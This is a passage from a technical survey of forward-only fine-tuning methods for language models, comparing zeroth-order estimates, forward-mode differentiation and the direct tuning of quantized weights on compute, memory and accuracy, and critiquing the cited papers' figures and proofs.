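A direct test comes from Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Avoiding Backpropagation*, a preprint that they published in 2026 as *Memory Savings at What Cost?*. They compared 16 ways of computing or estimating gradients on language and vision-language models, repeating each experiment three times. In the main experiments, every method tuned LoRA adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, on top of frozen 4-bit weights. Their accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, were:

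| Task | No tuning | Checkpointed backpropagation | MeZO | Two-point estimate, 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 23.5 | 94.2 | 80.5 | 86.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 51.6 | 88.3 | 58.2 | 60.0 |
| MultiRC (reading) | 52.8 | 85.2 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.3 | 54.3 | not run | 35.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.1 | 60.3 | not run | 56.8 |

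On AGNews, a step of checkpointed backpropagation used 434 trillion FLOP. A plain two-point step used 289 trillion, or two thirds as much, matching the 4-to-6 ratio predicted for checkpointed LoRA. Backpropagation converged after 1,500 steps and the two-point method after 8,700, so the two-point run used 3.8 times as much computation in total.

That figure makes the two-point method look better than it was, because its accuracy had settled at 73.6% while backpropagation reached 94.2%. Averaging ten directions raised accuracy to 86.7% but hardly reduced the number of steps, and the run used 37 times as much computation as backpropagation. Accumulating estimates over many steps reached 85.8% with 33 times as much. These ratios are close to the 43 and 46 from the MeZO and QZO papers. No forward-only run in the comparison matched backpropagation's accuracy on AGNews, however much computation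 it used.

The reported times are harder to use because they are inconsistent. Panchal and colleagues report that a two-point step took 65% as long as a checkpointed one, which fits the FLOP count. The two-point run needed 5.8 times as many steps, so it should take nearly four times as long overall, but their main claim is that backpropagation converges at most 34.8% faster. They also describe the memory use as comparable, although on this model the two-point method peaked at 6.0 GB and checkpointed backpropagation at 11.7 GB.

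The accuracy gaps that Panchal and colleagues report are probably too large. Their MeZO runs raised a Llama model's accuracy on BoolQ only from 51.6% to 58.2%, while Shang and colleagues used MeZO to raise the same model's accuracy from 66.1% to 83.4%, tuning all the weights in 16 bits. Panchal and colleagues' rank-1 adapters, 4-bit weights or learning rate may have lowered MeZO's accuracy. Their plain two-point method also lacked the prompt format that their MeZO runs used for classification, which Malladi and colleagues had found essential. The gap that Shang and colleagues report is too small, because their backpropagation baseline used plain gradient descent rather than Adam and also reached only 83.4%. Taking the better result for each method reduces the BoolQ gap between backpropagation and MeZO from 30 points to about 5, though the two teams may have tested on different examples.

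The studies also disagree about the effect of model size. The theory in *The Cost of Avoiding Backpropagation* uses the learning-rate limit that shrinks with the number of trainable weights, without the effective-rank argument, and Panchal and colleagues find that the accuracy gap widens as models or adapters grow. Malladi and colleagues found no such effect on speed. Taking 5.8 times as many steps is a far smaller slowdown than the number of weights in even the smallest adapters, so the worst-case theory is clearly too pessimistic. But an effective rank that grows moderately with the model would be consistent with both sets of results. The evidence on computation is much clearer. Backpropagation needs far less of it when the loss is differentiable and checkpointed LoRA or QLoRA fits in memory.

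### Training on rewards

The computation needed for forward-only training and for backpropagation compares differently when the score is a reward for an answer that the model has generated, such as 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Backpropagation can't differentiate such a reward. Reinforcement learning instead generates many answers, scores them, and uses backpropagation to make the tokens of the better answers more likely. Each update therefore starts with generating answers, which an evolution strategy also does to score its perturbed models.

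Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and learning from it with checkpointed LoRA takes another 6. An evolution strategy needs only the 2 for generation, so it can generate four times as many tokens with the same computation. Its advantage in time is smaller because generation uses the GPU inefficiently. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all the weights from memory for every token, so its arithmetic units are mostly idle unless it generates many answers in parallel. If generation runs at only a tenth of the speed, in FLOP per second, of a pass over finished text, its 2 FLOP take as long as 20 would in such a pass. Reinforcement learning then takes 26 units of time and the evolution strategy takes 20, so skipping the backward pass saves less than a quarter of the time.

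The larger change is in the quality of the gradient. With a cross-entropy loss, backpropagation gives the exact gradient for the batch, whereas the two-point estimate is mostly noise. With a reward, both methods estimate the gradient from the scores of a limited number of random attempts. Reinforcement learning varies the answers, and evolution strategies vary the weights. Both estimates are noisy, so there is no longer an obvious reason for the forward-only method to need 30 times as many attempts. Which method needs fewer depends on the task. Panchal and colleagues call it misguided to use zeroth-order methods for ordinary differentiable training, but accept that they may suit tasks without a derivative.

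A reward is still a poor substitute for a loss when correct answers exist. Malladi and colleagues used MeZO to maximize accuracy directly on RoBERTa-large. This reached 92.7% on SST-2, close to the 93.3% with cross-entropy, but only 68.6% on TREC, compared with 94.3% with cross-entropy. Accuracy changes only when a prediction switches between wrong and right, so many small improvements don't affect it.

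### A budget in GPU-hours

For a run on a given text, the estimate is

GPU-hours = (FLOP per parameter per token × parameters × tokens per step × steps) / (FLOP per second × 3,600)

This example assumes a model with 8 billion parameters, 1,000 training examples of 400 tokens, and a GPU that sustains 120 trillion FLOP per second, about what MeZO reached on an A100 with the 13-billion-parameter OPT. A two-point run of 20,000 steps, with 16 examples (6,400 tokens) per step, uses 4 × 8 billion × 6,400 × 20,000 = 4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and takes 9.5 GPU-hours. Checkpointed LoRA, with 625 steps of 8 examples, uses 9.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and takes 13 minutes. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, the two-point run would cost $19 and the LoRA run less than 50 cents. Someone who already owns a card too small for the LoRA run may well prefer to wait 9.5 hours for the two-point run.

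It is wise to add a margin to the calculated time. *GRZO* reports 4 to 8 hours on an eight-GPU node (32 to 64 GPU-hours) for one task with Llama3-8B or OPT-13B. Slower cards (some of the nodes had A6000s), evaluation during the run and imperfect scaling across eight GPUs could all contribute to the difference from the calculated time. Tuning the learning rate multiplies the total, since each value tried takes another run.

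Suppose a run trains on rewards, and the same model generates a million answers of 500 tokens each over the whole run, at a tenth of the speed above. Generating the answers takes 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and 185 GPU-hours with either reinforcement learning or an evolution strategy. Reinforcement learning with checkpointed LoRA takes another 56 GPU-hours to learn from the answers, for a total of 241. The evolution strategy takes fewer GPU-hours if it needs fewer than 1.3 million answers to reach the same result.

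## Forward-mode derivatives as an alternative to finite differences

The two-point estimate runs the model twice to find one slope, and the result is slightly wrong because the perturbation has a finite size. Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes the exact slope in a single pass. It has no backward pass, so it counts as forward-only fine-tuning, but it isn't a zeroth-order method because it computes a derivative. Unlike in ordinary use of the model, every operation has to handle rates of change as well as values.

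### Dual numbers and the forward gradient

Forward mode attaches to each number in the computation the rate at which that number changes as the weights move along a chosen direction z. A convenient notation is the dual number a + bu, where a is the value, b is its rate of change, and u is a symbol with the rule u² = 0. Ordinary algebra then reproduces the rules of calculus. For example, multiplying two dual numbers gives the product rule:

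(a₁ + b₁u)(a₂ + b₂u) = a₁a₂ + (a₁b₂ + b₁a₂)u

For example, the loss L = (w₁w₂)² can be computed with two operations, a multiplication p = w₁w₂ and a squaring L = p². Adding u times the direction z = (1.2, −0.4) to the weights w = (2, 1) changes them to 2 + 1.2u and 1 − 0.4u.

1. The multiplication gives p = (2 + 1.2u)(1 − 0.4u) = 2 + 0.4u.
2. The squaring gives L = (2 + 0.4u)² = 4 + 1.6u.

The loss is 4 and its slope along z is 1.6. Forward mode computes this slope without the gradient, but the gradient, (4, 8), gives the same value: 4 × 1.2 − 8 × 0.4 = 1.6. The two-point formula with ε = 0.1 gives 1.596.

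In a layer y = Wx, the product rule gives y′ = Zx + Wx′, where a prime marks a rate of change and Z is the part of z that belongs to W. Once the program has y and y′, it can discard x and x′, so it never accumulates activations from earlier layers. After the last layer it has the loss and the slope g·z.

Multiplying the slope by the direction gives the forward gradient, (g·z)z, which Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues named and tested in *Gradients without Backpropagation*. The two-point estimate approximates the same product with an error of order ε². The averaging argument for that estimate also applies to the forward gradient, which has no such error and therefore averages to exactly g. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2024) adds that a nonzero forward gradient always lies within 90° of the true gradient.

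Some papers use the term "forward gradient" more loosely. *SMELL* (2026), on tuning models for long inputs across many devices, uses it for an estimate computed from loss evaluations, as in MeZO.

### What an exact slope improves

Finite differences introduce two errors. Truncation error arises because the two-point quotient gives the average slope from w − εz to w + εz rather than the slope at w. Rounding error arises from subtracting two nearly equal losses. If each loss is accurate to 0.0001 and ε is 0.001, the slope can be off by up to 0.1. A smaller ε reduces truncation error but magnifies rounding error. Forward mode has no ε and doesn't subtract losses, so it avoids both errors, apart from the ordinary rounding in each operation.

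However, these errors only affect how far the weights move along z or, at worst, in which direction. A slope that is 5% too high has the same effect as a learning rate that is 5% too high. An exact slope doesn't remove the much larger error from picking one random direction among billions. It helps most when the losses are so imprecise that rounding could change the sign of the estimated slope.

A finite step can be an advantage. Malladi and colleagues note that forward mode drops the higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion, and that these terms may help training. The advantage is clear when the score is accuracy, because forward mode almost always returns a slope of zero, while a finite perturbation can change a prediction and reveal a difference in the score. The same applies when weights are rounded to integer codes.

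### Computation, memory and derivative rules

For full tuning, a forward-mode pass computes Wx, Zx and Wx′ in each layer. Each product takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is 6 FLOP, the same as ordinary backpropagation and 1.5 times as many as a two-point step. With LoRA, the frozen matrices have no Z, so the total should fall to about 4. But Panchal and colleagues report 432 trillion FLOP for a forward-mode step with LoRA, which is still 1.5 times as many as for a two-point step, so their figure probably includes computing Zx for the frozen matrices, which is unnecessary.

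Forward mode keeps a rate of change in memory alongside each live activation, which should roughly double the activation memory of a forward pass. Malladi and colleagues found that forward mode on RoBERTa-large used 0.83 GB of memory beyond the weights, about 2.5 times as much as inference but far less than backpropagation.

Forward mode's memory saving is much smaller when compared with checkpointed backpropagation. For Llama-2-7B and 2,048 tokens, it raises the earlier estimate of 1 GB for a forward pass to about 2 GB, compared with 1.5 GB for checkpointed LoRA. On Llama 3.1 8B, Panchal and colleagues likewise measured a peak of 12.2 GB for forward mode, slightly more than for checkpointed backpropagation and about twice as much as for the two-point method. At 32,768 tokens, forward mode should use slightly less memory than LoRA, roughly 24 GB against 27 GB for Llama-2-7B in 16 bits, but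 only if its software has a forward-derivative rule for FlashAttention.

Forward mode needs a derivative rule for every operation in the model. JAX, a numerical library from Google, provides these rules for standard operations, but in 2023 Malladi and colleagues found poor support for them in PyTorch, the most widely used library. Inference engines, which serve models at high throughput, usually rely on fused kernels, which combine several operations and come without derivative rules. Forward mode therefore saves memory but doesn't run on unmodified inference software. *BAFFLE* (Feng and colleagues, 2024) instead uses finite differences to train models across many devices. Its method needs only ordinary forward passes, so it is compatible with inference-only hardware and quantized models.

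Forward-mode differentiation can work with frozen quantized weights. A kernel that multiplies 4-bit weights by real-valued inputs can compute both Wx and its derivative Wx′, since they are the same kind of product. If the kernel also rounds its inputs to integers, the programmer has to supply a substitute for the zero derivative of rounding. Panchal and colleagues regard missing support for forward mode as largely an engineering problem that modern frameworks are solving. That view is fair for a laboratory that writes its own kernels, but less helpful to someone using a phone accelerator whose compiler accepts only a fixed list of operations.

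### Early tests on image models

The first results looked very favourable. *Gradients without Backpropagation* compared forward gradients with backpropagation on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using the same learning rate and number of steps for both. Forward gradients reached backpropagation's best validation loss in about half the time with logistic regression and a small convolutional network. With a three-layer network of 1.9 million weights, they took about a fifth of the time at one learning rate.

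The shared learning rate probably explains much of this, since a rate low enough for forward gradients slows backpropagation. *Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation For Optimization Algorithms* (2023) reports that the slowdown theory predicts for large numbers of parameters appears when the baseline is tuned as carefully as the new method. The MNIST tests also showed no practical difference in memory. In the three-layer network, a batch of 64 images produces about 65,000 activations in a layer of 1,024 units, while two such layers have over a million weights between them, so there was little activation memory to save.

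The noise in forward gradients became evident on larger problems. In *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses*, Ren, Kornblith and colleagues (2022) trained a network of 17 million weights on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The test error was 36.8% with backpropagation and 97.7% with forward gradients over all the weights, which means the network learned almost nothing from forward gradients.

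They reduced the noise in two ways. First, they perturbed each layer's outputs instead of its weights. The slope for a weight is δᵢxⱼ, where δᵢ is the slope for output i and xⱼ is input j. The inputs are already known, so only δ needs estimating. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then has 1,000 unknown slopes per example instead of a million, although the program has to keep x for the update. Second, they divided the network into small parts, each with its own loss, so that fewer random changes affected each measured slope. One of their larger networks had about 250,000 such losses.

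Together, the changes lowered the ImageNet error to 58.4%. Backpropagation with the same local losses reached 54.4%, so most of the remaining gap came from the local losses rather than the noisy estimates. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, forward gradients had a lower test error than backpropagation, 30.7% against 33.6%. Backpropagation was probably overfitting, since there was no data augmentation and it fitted the training images perfectly, while forward gradients got 19.4% of them wrong. Ren and colleagues also designed the network around its local losses, which someone tuning a downloaded language model can't do.

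*Can Forward Gradient Match Backpropagation?* (Fournier, Rivaud and colleagues, 2023) compares training ResNet-18, a standard network, with backpropagation and with forward gradients computed along random weight directions. On CIFAR-10, backpropagation reached 94.3% accuracy and forward gradients reached 50.0%. On ImageNet32, a low-resolution version of ImageNet, the accuracies were 53.7% and 4.9%.

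Replacing the random direction with the gradient of a small auxiliary network attached to each of the model's eight blocks raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 92.0%. The improvement seems to come from the auxiliary networks, because training each block directly on its auxiliary loss, without forward mode, gave the same accuracy. Computing these gradients also requires a short backward pass within each block.

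The same experiments give mixed evidence on whether the estimate gets worse as networks grow. When Fournier and colleagues made the network eight times as wide, which multiplies the size of most weight matrices by 64, accuracy fell from 38.9% to 29.6% with random output directions, but only from 49.6% to 48.7% with random weight directions. They took the decline as confirmation that the estimate gets worse with dimension, but the effect was slight for weight directions, the kind relevant to MeZO. All these networks started from random weights, so they lacked the favourable curvature that seems to help when tuning a pretrained model.

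### Spry: forward mode for language models

*Thinking Forward* (Panchal, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) introduces Spry, which applies forward mode to pretrained language models. Spry is designed for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, the server divides the LoRA adapters among the participating devices. Each device receives a seed, generates a random direction for its own adapters, computes the slope along it in one pass and updates those adapters. It then returns the new weights, or just the slope if the devices synchronize after every step.

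Spry divides the adapters among devices, so each slope covers fewer weights. Averaging full-size estimates from the same number of devices after every step would reduce the noise by a similar factor, but with Spry a device can take many steps before it sends back its results.

Most tests used RoBERTa-large, with data divided unevenly among 100 to 1,000 devices. The larger models had 4-bit base weights. The accuracies below, in percent, include the best backpropagation method and the best of three zeroth-order methods for each task:

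| Task and model | Backpropagation | Spry | Zeroth-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, RoBERTa-large | 93.1 | 87.9 | 76.9 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa-large | 92.1 | 91.5 | 84.4 |
| Yahoo (question topics), RoBERTa-large | 67.4 | 61.2 | 56.1 |
| MultiRC, Llama-2-7B | 72.5 | 68.7 | 64.6 |

Panchal and colleagues attribute forward mode's advantage over zeroth-order methods partly to exact slopes. Dividing the adapter weights among devices seems to matter more, because forward mode failed to converge when every device perturbed all 1.15 million adapter weights of RoBERTa-large. Applying the same division to a two-point method would have shown how much the exact slopes contribute, but neither of their two tests of the division did this.

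Spry tuned Llama-2-7B in 6.2 GB of memory, compared with 33.9 GB for backpropagation. But the backpropagation baseline stored all its activations instead of checkpointing, and they made up 84% of its total. Spry also used 1.5 to 2 times as much activation memory as zeroth-order methods. It converged faster than they did, but it was slower than backpropagation on the billion-parameter models.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

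The later comparison by Panchal and colleagues better isolates the effect of computing the slope exactly because it gave all methods the same adapters. Forward mode beat the plain two-point method by 1.1 to 6.9 percentage points across seven tasks. Its advantage over MeZO, which adds a prompt, was smaller. Both reached 80.5% on AG News, and forward mode led by 2.5 points on BoolQ and 1 point on MultiRC. Choosing a good prompt format can therefore help about as much as computing the slope exactly.

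Exact slopes don't guarantee stable training either. On GSM8K, the slopes stayed between −50 and 50 with plain gradient descent but grew 8 to 10 times as large with AdamW, whose running averages carry a rare large value into many later updates. Some runs ended in invalid numbers. Panchal and colleagues also wrote their own forward-mode code for a network of 25,348 parameters, which cut the time per step from 5.5 to 4.0 milliseconds. Convergence still took nine times as long as with backpropagation, but both methods used AdamW with the same learning rate, so better settings might narrow the gap.

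Other recent work tries to choose better directions. In *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation*, Wang, Markou and Campbell (2025) compute the directions using adjusted matrices of derivatives between layers. They report less bias and variance, with better performance in wider networks. They say the method has the potential to scale, but do not claim to have proven it on large models.

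*Moonwalk* (2026) computes exact weight gradients without using random directions. It first runs a memory-efficient backward pass to find the gradient with respect to the network's input, then reconstructs the weight gradients in a forward sweep. It trains networks more than twice as deep as ordinary backpropagation can in the same memory, at a similar speed. Because it needs a backward pass, it is an alternative to checkpointing rather than a forward-only method.

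### When to choose forward mode

Forward mode makes sense when the loss is differentiable, the software has all the required derivative rules, few weights are being tuned, and rounding makes finite differences unreliable. It also suits very long chains of simple operations, such as simulations with many time steps. *Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation For Optimization Algorithms* shows that forward mode's peak memory stays constant as the chain grows, while checkpointing's grows with the square root of the chain's length. If each step is too simple for recomputation to save anything, forward mode may be the only method that fits in memory.

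A transformer is a poor match for that case because it has only a few dozen layers, and each produces many intermediate values that checkpointing can discard and recompute. If a machine can run forward mode on a language model, checkpointed LoRA or QLoRA is therefore worth trying first, since both need similar memory at ordinary input lengths and provide the exact gradient. Finite differences are better for an unmodified inference engine, a score based on right or wrong answers, or a model whose integer weights themselves have to change.

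## Updating quantized weights directly

Small fine-tuning updates can be lost because a quantized weight can only change in whole steps from one code to the next. With a scale of 0.02, an update of 0.0006 is 0.03 of a step, so adding it to the code 53 and rounding to the nearest integer gives 53 again. Rounding removes any update smaller than half a step in the same way. The next update then starts from the same code, so the model may never change, however long the run lasts. Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu (2026) call this stagnation in *Quantized Evolution Strategies*.

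Perturbations are lost to rounding for the same reason. With ε = 0.001 and a quantization step of 0.02, an entry of z would have to exceed 10 to move a weight by half a step, and a normal distribution practically never produces such a value. After rounding, both perturbed models would be identical to the original, so their losses would not differ.

QLoRA avoids the problem by leaving the codes unchanged and training 16-bit adapters beside them. *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026) calls such a model "mixed" rather than "fully low-bit", because it still needs the high-precision adapters when it runs. This requirement matters on a chip with only integer arithmetic or in an inference engine that accepts only one weight format. Backpropagation can also produce fully low-bit models. LoQT, which is in the same paper's comparison, trains low-rank adapters and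 periodically merges them into the quantized weights. The methods in this section need only forward passes.

### Tuning only the scales

QZO also leaves the codes unchanged, but it adds nothing to the model. Shang and colleagues use MeZO's loop to tune the quantization scales instead of the weights. The scales are real numbers and can change by small amounts.

Each scale controls a group of weights, 128 in the 4-bit tests. Suppose a group with a scale of 0.02 includes the codes 5, −2 and 0, which stand for 0.10, −0.04 and 0. Raising the scale to 0.021 changes these weights to 0.105, −0.042 and 0. Every weight in the group grows or shrinks by the same percentage, so QZO can't raise one weight relative to the others, turn a positive weight negative or move a weight that is zero. OPT-6.7B has 50 million scales for 6.65 billion weights, so QZO still has many values to tune, but it can't make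 most of the changes that MeZO could.

The scales need enough precision to record small updates. Shang and colleagues use a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ and limit the measured slope to 100, so one update changes a scale by at most 10⁻⁵ times its noise entry. Near 0.01, adjacent 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ apart, so rounding would also erase many of these updates. Keeping the scales in 32 bits during the run avoids this and takes only 0.2 GB for 50 million scales.

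On Llama-2-7B, QZO used about a third of MeZO's memory. The scores below are accuracies in percent, except on SQuAD, a question-answering task scored by how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. In RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Memory is the peak usage when processing one sequence at a time.

| Method | Weights | Memory | SST-2 | RTE | CB | BoolQ | SQuAD |
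|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 4-bit | – | 58.5 | 53.4 | 35.7 | 64.6 | 53.6 |
| QZO | 4-bit | 5.0 GB | 90.0 | 59.2 | 69.6 | 68.2 | 85.5 |
| MeZO | 16-bit | 14.8 GB | 83.5 | 58.1 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 80.7 |
| Backpropagation, plain gradient descent | 16-bit | 26.0 GB | 92.8 | 63.2 | 60.7 | 75.0 | 83.7 |

Shang and colleagues describe QZO as on par with MeZO. Llama-2-7B is the most favourable case for QZO. Across three models and five tasks, QZO scored higher than MeZO six times, lower eight times and the same once. Its worst result was on CB with Llama-3.1-8B, where it reached 69.6% and MeZO reached 91.1%. CB has only 56 test examples, so the gap is 12 examples. In all 15 cases, QZO improved on the untuned 4-bit model.

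QZO also took about half as long as MeZO. On one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, tuning OPT-6.7B on SST-2 took 2 hours 16 minutes with QZO and 4 hours 26 minutes with MeZO. Shang and colleagues attribute the speedup to the inference kernels for quantized models. QZO probably also saves time because it generates noise only for the small number of scales, while MeZO has to generate noise for every weight four times per update.

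QLoRA is a stronger baseline. On OPT-6.7B it scored 96.1% on SST-2 and 84.1% on RTE, compared with 87.6% and 61.7% for QZO, and its memory use peaked at 5.6 GB, compared with 4.8 GB. It needed checkpointing and an optimizer that can move its states to ordinary memory, but both are standard. Shang and colleagues also tried a hybrid that trains adapters with forward passes for the first half of the run, then tunes the remaining scales. It reached 93.3% on SST-2 in 8,000 steps instead of 20,000, but did no better than QZO on RTE.

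The QZO experiments went down to 2 bits with Llama-2-13B, which took 5.78 GB. At 2 bits, the codes are positions in a table of stored vectors rather than points on a regular grid, and QZO tunes one scale per output channel. Accuracy rose from 57.6% to 80.5% on SST-2 and from 46.4% to 55.4% on CB, and the SQuAD score rose from 55.4 to 59.4. The gains on RTE and BoolQ were 1.4 points and 1 point, small enough that they could be due to chance. These runs also tuned the unquantized parts of the model, so the scales alone may not account for the improvement.

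### What clipping does to QZO's estimate

QZO clips the measured slope along z to between −100 and 100. Without clipping, a Llama-2-7B run produced extreme slopes and then an invalid loss. Shang and colleagues give an incorrect proof that the clipped estimate is still unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true gradient.

It separates the batches whose slopes are within the limit from those whose slopes exceed it, and treats the second group as averaging to zero because z does. But a slope above 100 means z points uphill, and a slope below −100 means z points downhill. Multiplying z by the clipped slope reverses the downhill draws, so all the draws in this group point uphill and don't cancel.

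For normally distributed noise and a loss that is nearly linear over the perturbation, the true average is simple to work out. The slope g·z depends only on the part of z that lies along the gradient g. The rest of z still averages to zero, so the estimate keeps the direction of g. Only its length changes:

average clipped estimate = g × P(|g·z| < C)

Here C is the limit and P is the probability that the slope stays within it. The slope's standard deviation is |g|, the length of the gradient. With C = 100, P is 0.95 for a gradient of length 50, 0.68 for length 100 and 0.38 for length 200.

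Within one batch, clipping therefore acts like a lower learning rate. Over several batches, it can change the direction of the average update, because it shrinks large gradients more than small ones. If one batch has the gradient (200, 0) and another has (0, 50), the mean is (100, 25), but the clipped estimates average about (38, 24).

Ordinary gradient clipping has a similar bias, and practitioners accept it because clipping stops a few extreme batches from ruining a run. That benefit justifies QZO's clipping better than the proof does. Shang and colleagues are right that clipping reduces the variance, but the limit must be chosen with some care. On SST-2, Llama-2-7B learned too little with limits up to 50, did well from 75 to 150, and became unstable above that.

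### Rounding at random

*QuZO* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changes the quantized codes directly, using stochastic rounding. An update of 0.03 steps becomes 1 with 3% probability and 0 otherwise, so its average is still 0.03. A weight that repeatedly receives this update moves one step about every 33 updates on average.

QuZO rounds the perturbations in the same way, so a perturbation moves a small share of the codes by a whole step instead of moving every weight a little. The two-point estimate uses the perturbation z twice, first to perturb the weights and then to turn the measured slope into an update. If an entry of z is 0.3, its contribution to the estimate should be proportional to its square, 0.09. Random rounding turns 0.3 into 1 with a probability of 30% and otherwise into 0, so using the same rounded value both times would give an average square of 0.3, which is too large.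 QuZO therefore rounds each entry twice, independently, and uses one result for the perturbation and the other for the update. Both results are 1 only 9% of the time, so their product averages 0.09.

A single rounding is probably less harmful than this suggests. If all weights share the same noise distribution and rounding grid, the rounding inflates the estimate equally for all of them, and a lower learning rate compensates. Xu and colleagues use a single rounding and still train 4-bit models. However, Zhou and colleagues found that 4-bit training of OPT-1.3B failed to converge with a single rounding, while with double rounding it reached about the same loss as 8-bit training.

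The larger drawback of stochastic rounding is the noise it adds to the weights. Suppose a weight's updates are randomly +0.03 or −0.03 of a step, as they might be when the estimate is mostly noise. With real-valued weights, 100 such updates move the weight by about 0.3 of a step (one standard deviation). With stochastic rounding, they move it by about 1.7 steps, which is large for a 4-bit weight with only 16 codes. An 8-bit grid over the same range is about 18 times finer, which reduces this noise by a factor of about four.

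Zhou and colleagues compared QuZO with backpropagation that runs in the same low precision. Such training relies on the straight-through estimator, which pretends during the backward pass that rounding has a slope of 1. Their scores for Llama-2-7B include ReCoRD, which asks for the missing name in a news passage, and DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic:

| Method | Weights / activations | SST-2 | MultiRC | ReCoRD | SQuAD | DROP |
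|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | full precision | 95.4 | 65.1 | 81.0 | 90.7 | 51.4 |
| MeZO | full precision | 94.8 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 46.8 |
| Backpropagation | 8-bit / 8-bit | 90.8 | 50.6 | 74.8 | 70.1 | 20.1 |
| QuZO | 8-bit / 8-bit | 92.0 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 77.7 | 30.1 |
| Backpropagation | 4-bit / 8-bit | 86.4 | 51.9 | 73.2 | 30.0 | 10.1 |
| QuZO | 4-bit / 8-bit | 91.6 | 60.6 | 78.2 | 68.1 | 21.8 |

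QuZO clearly beats backpropagation through rounded numbers, but practitioners would normally use a method such as QLoRA, which keeps its gradients and adapters in higher precision. QuZO also remains well behind full-precision backpropagation on SQuAD and DROP. Its 4-bit results on these two tasks are uncertain, because an appendix gives 78.1 and 31.8 for what appears to be the same setting. Both figures are exactly ten points higher, so one of the tables probably contains a typo.

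With 4-bit weights but 32-bit activations, QuZO scored 82.8 on SQuAD and 37.3 on DROP, so rounding the activations lowers scores considerably. When Zhou and colleagues tuned LoRA adapters on an 8-bit Llama-2-7B, QuZO scored 80.0 on SQuAD with 8-bit updates, while MeZO scored 87.0 with 32-bit updates. The precision of the perturbations hardly matters by comparison. On RoBERTa-large with 8-bit weights, accuracy on SST-2 was 92.5% with 8-bit perturbations and 93.1% with 2-bit ones.

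For Llama-2-13B with adapters, Zhou and colleagues report 73.8 on SQuAD with QuZO at 4 bits and 62.3 with backpropagation. The baseline must be poorly tuned, because full-precision backpropagation on the smaller 7B model reached 90.7.

Zhou and colleagues report that QuZO uses 7.2 GB of memory to fine-tune 8-bit Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, compared with 21.3 GB for backpropagation at the same precision. On 4-bit OPT-1.3B, they report 3.7 GB for QuZO and 20.5 GB for QLoRA. That model's weights take about 0.65 GB, so activations must account for most of QLoRA's total, and checkpointing would avoid storing many of them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet built a training framework on real low-precision kernels, so the accuracy results are better established than any saving in time or energy.

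### Carrying the rounding error forward

Quantized Evolution Strategies (QES), the method by Xu and colleagues, saves the part of each update that rounding would discard and adds it to the next one. Engineers have long used the same idea, delta-sigma modulation, to represent a smooth signal with a few coarse levels. One update runs as follows:

1. For each member of the population, draw noise from a seed, multiply it by σ and round it at random to whole steps.
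2. Add the rounded noise to the codes, skipping any change that would take a code out of range (0 to 15 for 4 bits).
3. Let each perturbed model answer the questions, score the answers and normalize the scores.
4. Combine the rounded noise and the scores into the estimate ĝ, as in an ordinary evolution strategy.
5. Compute u = αĝ + γe for each weight, where α is the learning rate, e is the error saved from the previous update and γ is a decay factor of at most 1.
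6. Round u to the nearest whole number, add the result to the code and save the remainder as the new e.

Suppose that αĝ is 0.03 at every update for some weight. The value of u before rounding is then:

| Update | No decay (γ = 1) | Decay of 0.9 (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.195 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.244 |
| 17 | 0.51, so the code moves by 1 | 0.250 |

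Without decay, the weight first moves at update 17, leaving a saved error of −0.49, and then moves about once every 33 updates. A real-valued weight would change at the same rate. With a decay of 0.9, the saved error loses a tenth of its value at each update and levels off at 0.03 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.3. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the weight never moves.

A steady update has an effect only if it exceeds 0.5 × (1 − γ) of a step, so a decay of 0.9 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05. Decay also delays the effect of updates above the threshold. Steady updates of 0.06 of a step first move the weight on the 18th update with this decay, and on the 9th without it.

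This conflicts with the theory that Xu and colleagues give for the method. They define a virtual real-valued weight Θ = W + e, the code plus the saved error, and show that it changes by exactly αĝ at each update. The code would then always stay within half a step of a full-precision run. But their derivation drops the decay factor that appears in the algorithm. With the factor restored, the change is

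Θₜ₊₁ = Θₜ + αĝ − (1 − γ)eₜ

and the last term vanishes only if γ = 1. Even then, the model computes ĝ at the rounded weights rather than at Θ, so the path is that of a full-precision sum of these estimates, not of a separate full-precision run.

Noise probably explains why the method still works with a decay of 0.9. The updates in a real run scatter widely around their mean. If they average 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.09, then before any code moves, u settles around 0.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A fluctuation of one standard deviation is then enough to carry u to 0.5, while reaching −0.5 would take a fluctuation four times as large. If the updates had the same scatter but averaged zero, u would be past one threshold or the other between 1 and 2% of the time. Xu and colleagues saw a similar share of weights, about 1%, change at each update.

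### Rebuilding the saved error from seeds

Saving the errors takes a lot of memory. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the 4-bit codes take 3.5 GB and the errors, stored in 16 bits, take another 14 GB, as much as the model's weights would take in 16 bits. Anyone with that much memory could keep the weights in 16 bits and avoid the rounding problem during the run.

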